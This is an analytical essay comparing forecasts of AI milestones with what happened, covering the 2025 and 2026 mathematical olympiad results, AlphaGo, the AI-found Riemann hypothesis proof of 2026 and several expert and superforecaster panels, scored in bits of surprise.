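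Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is about medium and 50 is "brutal". The table gives his ratings and describes the solutions, drawing on Burnham and on Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explains in a sentence |
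| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Google's model gave a classical proof, OpenAI's more than 300 lines of algebra |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not solve it |

Only six of the 630 students fully solved problem 6, which asked for the smallest possible value of a quantity and a proof that no smaller value was possible. The answer is much lower than the obvious guess of 4,048, and Burnham infers from the scores that no language model found it. OpenAI's team used a great deal of computing power on the problem. Sheryl Hsu recalled in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the model eventually answered "No answer". She was disappointed, but also pleased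 that it had not invented a proof.

### The dispute over the announcement

The 2025 contest was the first to which the organisers invited AI companies. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported that the cooperating companies had met the organisers on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, so that the students would get attention first. OpenAI, which was not part of this arrangement, published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. One of the coordinators for problem 6 said the jury and coordinators generally felt that this was "rude and inappropriate".

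Noam Brown, another member of OpenAI's team, replied that the company had consulted a member of the olympiad's board, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. He said the organisers had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, but never to one in ordinary language. Google announced its own result on 21 July, after getting permission to do so early.

The objection to OpenAI's grading matters more for the record. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, pointed out that OpenAI's graders had not used the olympiad's official marking guidelines. But OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them, and Mowshowitz thought somebody would have spotted a mistake serious enough to lose marks. A reader who ignored OpenAI's score would still have Google's. The olympiad's review confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but it did not cover the model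 or how Google had run it.

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a more general problem, that results depend on the conditions of the test. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, lets all six work together, submits only their best solution, or quietly withdraws the team if nobody succeeds. Students who could not reliably win bronze under normal rules might then win gold. Tao said he would not comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance. He added that he did not mean any single result, though many readers took his remark as a rebuke to OpenAI.

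Tao's comparison fits both companies to some extent, because running many lines of thought at once is rather like letting a team confer. Mowshowitz answered that an AI can also do this in practical use, and that almost any ordinary student would still score zero with all this help. Both points can be true, since the golds are good evidence that the two systems could solve these problems but poor evidence of how much computing it took. The earlier forecasts included a limit on time but seldom covered computing.

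### Who had expected it?

Cole Wyeth, a commenter on LessWrong, wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that the timing, July 2025, and the lab, OpenAI, had not been obvious. Baker had been fairly confident that Google would be first.

Wyeth had bet on a gold in a prediction market, buying shares at about 20%, and so presumably thought the chance was higher than that. In the same discussion, Wyeth described olympiad problems as the type that language models should be able to solve, and took little interest in the date. So Wyeth had expected a gold eventually, but the purchase is only weak evidence of a more precise forecast.

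Samin made a stronger claim. He recalled betting in 2023 that an AI gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely. If he remembered it correctly, that was a good forecast, since the median prediction at the time was 2028. He also said that the markets had been "incredibly underpriced" for the past year. But his old bet doesn't show that he would have disagreed with a price of 44% for the 2025 contest, because a 70% chance by 2027 does not imply a 70% chance in 2025.

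Others who found the result unsurprising cited no earlier forecast. Elon Musk called it "already borderline trivial for AI", although his company's model, Grok 4, had just scored 11.9% on the same exam. Yuchen Jin, an AI entrepreneur, wrote that the golds were no surprise to anyone who remembered AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. That comparison might justify expecting a machine to win gold eventually, but not in any particular year.

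David White, who describes himself as a professional mathematician, said that the result was "right on time". He was referring to a graph by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Olympiad contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, and by mid-2025 the trend had reached tasks of about that length. METR had published the trend before the olympiad, but its tasks were mostly in software, and White applied the trend to the olympiad only afterwards. Even so, he compared the news to "a kind of dying" for someone whose identity rests on being good at mathematics.

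OpenAI's researchers remembered having doubts. Wei recalled that in his first week, Brown asked him when a model would win a gold, and he thought 2025 "really unlikely". About two months before the contest, Brown wanted to bet on success. A colleague told him there was "really no chance" and would have taken two-to-one odds against it, which Brown understood to mean a probability below one third. The colleague decided that betting against the team would be bad for morale, so they never made the bet and no record of it exists. By the contest, Wei said, the team felt it had "a strong shot", but its members had seen results that outsiders had not.

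These memories may exaggerate the doubt, because a team of three that surprised its own company makes a good story. However, hindsight bias would normally have made people remember more confidence than they had. The memories also match what Brown wrote on the day, that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". At least some insiders with access to unpublished work gave a gold no better odds than the public markets did.

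Brown also wrote that many people had considered this milestone "years away", and Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, said that it had come much sooner than most experts predicted. Both statements fit the forecasts of 2022, when experts in the tournament gave a median date of 2030, but not the forecasts of 2025 for a gold by any kind of AI. Brown, though, was talking about a general language model without tools. Almost nobody had published a forecast for that, but Burnham had, and thought it might come as soon as 2026.

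### A moon landing or a tie for 27th place

Even people who were equally surprised by the golds disagreed about how much they mattered. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought they might come to be seen as a "moon-landing moment". Marcus and Davis, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the performance "awfully impressive" but the moon-landing comparison "simply preposterous". Each model had scored 35 points, which tied it for 27th place with 45 students in a contest for school students. Popular Science's headline, *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, referred to the five students who had scored 42.

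Marcus and Davis were more interested in whether the methods would work elsewhere, but neither company had given outsiders a way to judge this. They noticed that OpenAI's proofs were full of fragments and reassurances, unlike those of any earlier language model. This suggested to them that OpenAI's system was not simply a standard language model, and made them doubt that it would be as widely useful as one.

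They also reported that two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, to solve the same five problems. The researchers led the model through several steps and gave it hints on two of the problems. If their result is sound, a public model already had much of the ability behind the golds, and the companies had found ways to bring it out.

Burnham came to a similar view in August, arguing in a piece for Epoch AI that the contest had revealed little because it contained no problem rated between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so it was not clear that language models had caught up with it. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 at the USAMO. In the spring, Burnham had written that public models seemed to have much of what they needed to solve such problems. He is a rare example of someone who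 found a result unremarkable and had said something similar beforehand, although in July he had still given a language model only a 60% chance of solving three problems.

Burnham thought the improvement was in reliability. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and the graders found no logical gap in the solutions to problems 1 to 5. This is hard because, as with five straight wins at Go, a model needs an 87% chance on each problem to have an even chance of getting all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13 points were at most 37% of the 35 available on those problems. Going from there to full marks is a large improvement, even if every problem was of a kind that some model had solved before.

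Mathematicians were mainly unsure whether this would help with research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own olympiad gold, he could not help anyone there with their research. He wrote that it was "a big open question" whether machines would get from school techniques to modern research. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, called the golds "immensely impressive". He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He pointed out that research takes months or years, while an olympiad problem takes an hour and a half.

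### After the 2026 contest

In 2025, Popular Science could name only one olympiad milestone that AI had yet to reach, a perfect score. At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students got full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said that their models also got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that no language model had done this before under the olympiad's official judging.

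Gold-level performance has also become cheap. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the coding-tool company Cline describes running eight models on the 2026 problems and having the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline has an interest in such comparisons, and it reports only one run at that price, so the score could be luck.

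AI has since proved major open results in mathematics too. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The work also proved the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, November 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed both results.

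Litt had said only that this was not clearly in sight, and that he expected many of the obstacles to AI research in mathematics to fall during his career. Marcus and Davis had gone further. Before the 2025 contest, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". Schmidt was closer than they were, since the proof appeared a few months after his deadline.

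Wei had been no better at foreseeing the proof, which came sixteen months after his team's gold. In the interview after the gold, Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked whether models would be solving the Millennium Prize problems a year later. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. Wei said they were "still very far away", since whole fields had spent lifetimes on them with little progress on most.

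## The records compared: who was surprised, by how much and why

The table puts the main numerical forecasts from the Go and mathematics cases on one scale. Lead time runs from the forecast to the day the public learned the result.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | What happened | Probability | Bits of surprise | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 to Jan 2016 | Metaculus crowd | A program beat a Go professional | 20–30% | 1.7–2.3 | Up to 5 weeks |
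| Before the match | Hajin Lee, Go professional | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 50% | 1.0 | Under 7 weeks |
| Before the match | Two sceptics on Good Judgment Open | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 5% and 8% | 4.3 and 3.6 | Under 6 weeks |
| 8 March 2016 | Good Judgment Open crowd | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 65% | 0.6 | 4 days |
| Aug 2021 | Hypermind crowd | MATH score of 50.3% or higher | Under 5% | Over 4.3 | 10 months |
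| Feb 2022 | Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 3.6 | 3 years 5 months |
| Feb 2022 | Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | 2.6 | 3 years 5 months |
| Oct 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 2 years 9 months |
| Oct 2022 | Tournament experts | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 2 years 9 months |
| After July 2024 | Manifold traders | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 69% | 0.5 | About a year |
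| Spring 2025 | Manifold traders | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 82% | 0.3 | About 3 months |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 45% | 1.2 | Days |
| July 2025 | Burnham | A language model solved five olympiad problems | At most 5% | At least 4.3 | Days |

For MATH, the probability is that of a score at least as high as the actual one. Any exact score is unlikely beforehand, so using the probability of the exact score would make every result look surprising.

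A long lead time doesn't excuse a large surprise, because forecasters who know little about what AI will do in three years can avoid extreme probabilities. The superforecasters' 2.3% was extreme, since it suits only events that happen about once in 43 tries. The exact figure depends on how the organisers filled in a curve, but the superforecasters were also surprised elsewhere in the same tournament. The probabilities published by the Forecasting Research Institute work out at 3.8 bits of surprise for the superforecasters on MMLU, 3.4 on MATH and 2.3 on QuALITY, compared with 2.0, 2.2 and 1.2 for the experts.

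### Why GPT-3 and "ten years" have no row

GPT-3 is missing because nobody is on record as giving a probability to a defined event before May 2020. The closest is the 60% that a forum reader reported after seeing the paper. Someone could have asked in April 2020 whether a text predictor would soon add three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but anyone who thought of that question would already have imagined the part that surprised people. Bits of surprise measure how unlikely a forecaster thought an event was, so they can't measure surprise at an event the forecaster never considered.

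Rémi Coulom's May 2014 estimate of "maybe ten years" is missing for a different reason. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 22 months later, and Coulom's surprise depends on how he would have spread his probability around 2024. If he thought a win was equally likely in each year until it happened, with even odds of it coming within ten years, he gave those 22 months a 12% chance, or 3.1 bits of surprise. If he pictured a bell curve centred on 2024, with a 95% chance of the win coming within six years of that date, he gave them 0.3%, or about 8 bits.

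The 2022 tournament offers a rough test of the first assumption, because its participants gave both a median date and a probability for 2025. With a constant yearly chance, the superforecasters' median of 2035 would imply about a 16% chance of a gold by the end of 2025, but they gave 2.3%. The experts' median of 2030 would imply about 25%, but they gave 8.6%. People who name a distant date may therefore give the early years much less probability than a constant yearly chance would. If so, the constant-chance figure understates Coulom's surprise.

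A date forecast is easier to convert to a probability when it includes quartiles. In October 2024, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026 and a lower quartile of March 2025. Linear interpolation between those dates gives a probability of about 31% by July 2025, or 1.7 bits of surprise. The table excludes this forecast because neither winning company had released its model as open source.

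### Did surprise shrink as the event came closer?

Surprise at the olympiad result fell from at least 2.6 bits for forecasts made in 2022 to 0.3 bits for those made in the spring of 2025, though it rose again just before the contest. The forecasts came from different groups of people, so the fall doesn't show one group learning. Go has no comparable series because its two crowd forecasts concern different events.

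Forecasters kept moving their date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis earlier, but the proof still surprised them. In November 2025 the Metaculus estimate was December 2059, according to a related question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). By July 2026 it was in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Days before the proof came out on 20 November, it was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). The estimate had moved about 24 years earlier in twelve months and was still nine years too late. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers current, so their real expectation was probably earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

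### Knowing the game and knowing the machine

Specialists seem to have been more surprised than general forecasters in Go, but less surprised in mathematics. Before the Lee Sedol match, the general forecasting crowds gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, while only about 16% of the Go players who voted on a forum picked it to win. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four AI questions.

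Differences in what the specialists knew about explain much of the conflict. The forum voters knew Go, while the tournament had recruited people who knew AI. People who knew the task well often expected little of machines. Lee Sedol predicted that he would lose one game at most. Christiano, a former olympiad contestant, later blamed his 8% estimate partly on overrating the difficulty of his own field. Häggström reports that Terence Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis a month before the proof.

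People who knew the machines generally made better forecasts, but with so few cases this is a tendency at most. Hiroshi Yamashita, for example, predicted in 2011 that Go programs would be superhuman by 2015. There are many exceptions, including Coulom, Jonathan Schaeffer and the doubting colleague of OpenAI's olympiad team.

### Would extending the trend have done better?

Extending the long-term trend would have given roughly the right year for Go, and it worked for GPT-3's average loss. But forecasters had no useful series to extend for GPT-3's arithmetic, for the MATH benchmark in August 2021, or for the olympiad before DeepMind's score in 2024.

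Extrapolation therefore helped where someone had measured the right quantity for several years, but a forecaster also had to believe that the trend would continue. In 2014, the people closest to computer Go had reasons to think that progress had slowed.

### A technique, a budget or a secret

Forecasters in these cases lacked information about future techniques, spending or both. In 2014, Coulom did not know about the value network or the resources that DeepMind would put into Go. Part of what those who doubted GPT-3 did not foresee was that a laboratory would pay for a model of that size, which few laboratories had thought worthwhile. The tournament's participants in 2022 did not know about the reinforcement learning technique behind the later reasoning models.

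The Metaculus crowd of December 2015 lacked only the news that Fan Hui had already lost to AlphaGo. Forecasters of the Riemann hypothesis were in a similar position. Mowshowitz describes Levent Alpöge's own timeline, which dates the proof to 16 November, four days before the announcement, so anyone who made a forecast in those four days was estimating the chance of something that had already happened.

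Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, the model Alpöge used to find the proof. Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The surprise was therefore 11 bits, twice that of the superforecasters at the olympiad gold. Claude later listed several errors in its forecast. The largest was that it had not treated the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof. WJK had made much the same argument in 2016, when a superforecaster ignored what DeepMind's choice of date implied about its program.

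Forecasters can correct for each of these gaps in a different way. They can allow for a large budget by saying what would happen if a rich company took up the problem, though almost nobody did this for Go. They can allow for an unknown technique by giving a wider range of dates. To allow for secret results, they can consider how long laboratories usually wait before announcing one. The result of the Fan Hui match was kept secret for three months.

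### Forecasts that ran early

The table includes only results that AI achieved. Some forecasts predicted milestones that AI failed to reach on time, and a list of those would suggest that forecasters overestimated progress.

One candidate comes from the computer game StarCraft II. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), a Metaculus question from November 2019, offered forecasters a range of dates that ended on 30 November 2023. No AI had beaten a top-10 player by then. The question drew 154 forecasters, but the displayed value is the closing forecast, made when the deadline had almost passed, so it doesn't show whether forecasters in 2019 expected an earlier win. The four-year range suggests that the question's author thought a win in that period was plausible. It is also unclear how hard anyone tried to beat a top player, and computer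 Go also made slow progress when few people worked on it.

Miles Brundage, who had argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it looked, left a much better record of his own errors. He published forecasts in early 2017 and scored them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). By his count, seven of the eleven he could score came true. His stated probabilities add up to 7.75, so he was only slightly overconfident on the total. His Brier score was 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time.

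In all four misses, AI fell short of what Brundage had predicted:

- He gave 70% to superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game.
- He gave 70% to impressive progress in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another.
- He gave 60% to essentially solving speech recognition.
- He gave 60% to a program using deep learning finishing in the top three of a yearly StarCraft tournament. The best one came fourth.

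Brundage forecast most accurately when he could extend an existing trend, and less accurately when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". For a set of about 50 Atari games, he predicted that the best system's median score would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's, and it was 434%. But the researcher Marc Bellemare told him that this system had used far more computing power than earlier ones. With resources like those of 2016, the best score Brundage knew of was 223%, so his forecast would have been too optimistic about the methods alone.

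People have been predicting human-level AI too early since at least the 1960s. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, as Muehlhauser records. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed.

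Collections of forecasts like this also have a selection problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one set of individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely in the medium term. The early optimism was real, but most of it came from people who wanted to talk about the subject.

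### A year of forecasts with the misses left in

A survey gives a fairer sample when its organisers choose the questions beforehand and report every answer. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran such a survey for 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

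| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
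| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They did worse on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did, a surprise of 1.7 bits. The computer security and autonomy ratings also rose, which the forecasters had thought more likely than not, so their surprise was smaller, at 0.7 bits for computer security and 0.6 for autonomy.

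Two features of the survey make the benchmark forecasts look more impressive than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 275 ranked participants who answered after the announcement and 138 who answered before it, so most had already seen more than half of the year's gain in mathematics. The participants were also already expecting rapid progress. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half thought machines would do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

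Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts that AI will rapidly take over AI research, ranked between 10th and 41st, and each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

Epoch AI's reading of the participants' reasons suggests that some underestimated Cybench scores because they judged the test hard and didn't extend its trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking. Extending the trend would still have underestimated revenue. Many participants assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling a corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

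The fuller samples therefore show errors in both directions. Enthusiasts predicted human-level AI too early, Brundage's forecasts for 2017 were slightly too optimistic, and the crowds of 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated progress in language and mathematics. By 2025, people who followed AI closely were about right on benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue.

### Have forecasters adjusted since the golds?

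The Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly panel in 2025 to track expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts, most of whom predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies did.

Weeks after the olympiad golds, the median expert on the panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Those with low forecasts argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and several thought AI would need an entirely new design. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within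 a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. Hassabis's prediction was off by about two months and wrong about the company.

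This looks like another large surprise for the panel, but the rules make it hard to score. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts it, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median. The proofs of 2026 can't count before late 2028. The only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years to be accepted, and a similar delay would push acceptance of the 2026 proofs past 2030. Experts who gave 10% for 2027 had either overlooked the rule or were forecasting only whether AI would find a solution by then. If they meant the latter, their surprise was 3.3 bits.

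At least one group of forecasters expected something similar. By January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had put the chance at 58%, so the surprise would be 0.8 bits if the 2026 proofs count. That question also allowed human solutions. Metaculus' stricter *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) still had a median forecast of December 2035 in June 2026, though only 17 people had answered.

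The panel's gap between experts and superforecasters had meanwhile closed. For a Millennium problem by 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on at least one question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

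One of that survey's forecasts was also tested unusually quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any measured model could complete 80% of the time took a skilled human 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so most of the growth that the panel had expected by the end of the year had already appeared.

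The panel's forecasts had been close to the long-run trend, under which these task lengths doubled a little less than twice a year. From 1.5 hours, that would give about 3.8 by December. Ajeya Cotra (2026), an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, had started from the same trend in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She was predicting the length of task that models complete half the time, which was then about five hours. The trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. A month later she judged this too low. In November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Extrapolation failed here because progress had sped up.

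A straight-line projection did better at predicting AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI systems' scores on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about open questions. The line reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably drawn level by July 2026, although the margins of error still overlapped.

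Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group later estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as it had predicted. At that pace, something expected after 24 months would take 27 to 34 months. Yet a few months earlier, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had said that AI was improving at programming faster than the group had expected.

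Forecasters have adjusted modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Markets can move much more. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but called the jump an overreaction, much like the crowd's loss of faith in Lee Sedol after two games.

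### Remembering what one expected of AI

Some people's memories about AI can be checked against the record. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance, but the crowds had given it about 65%. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, caught himself making a similar mistake while writing about the Riemann proof. He had remembered an older text as closer to the news than it was. He meant to cite a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander as an early discussion of AI and the Riemann hypothesis, but when he looked it up, he found that it was about P versus NP.

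Other memories are harder to check. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published after he learned of the proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a dinner the night before the announcement. Someone asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, and he answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. The other guests could confirm this, but he gave no probability, so the remark shows only that he hadn't ruled out an early proof.

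People also revise their estimates of how hard a problem was once it is solved. After the proof, someone suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had perhaps been easier than expected. Häggström recounts that Nate Soares, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted this but replied that finding much better AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. Such revisions are reasonable if people remember how hard the problem had looked.

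The 264 panellists who gave forecasts in both 2025 and 2026 would make a good sample for measuring that directly. Fischhoff and Beyth's 1972 questionnaire about surprise would need little change.
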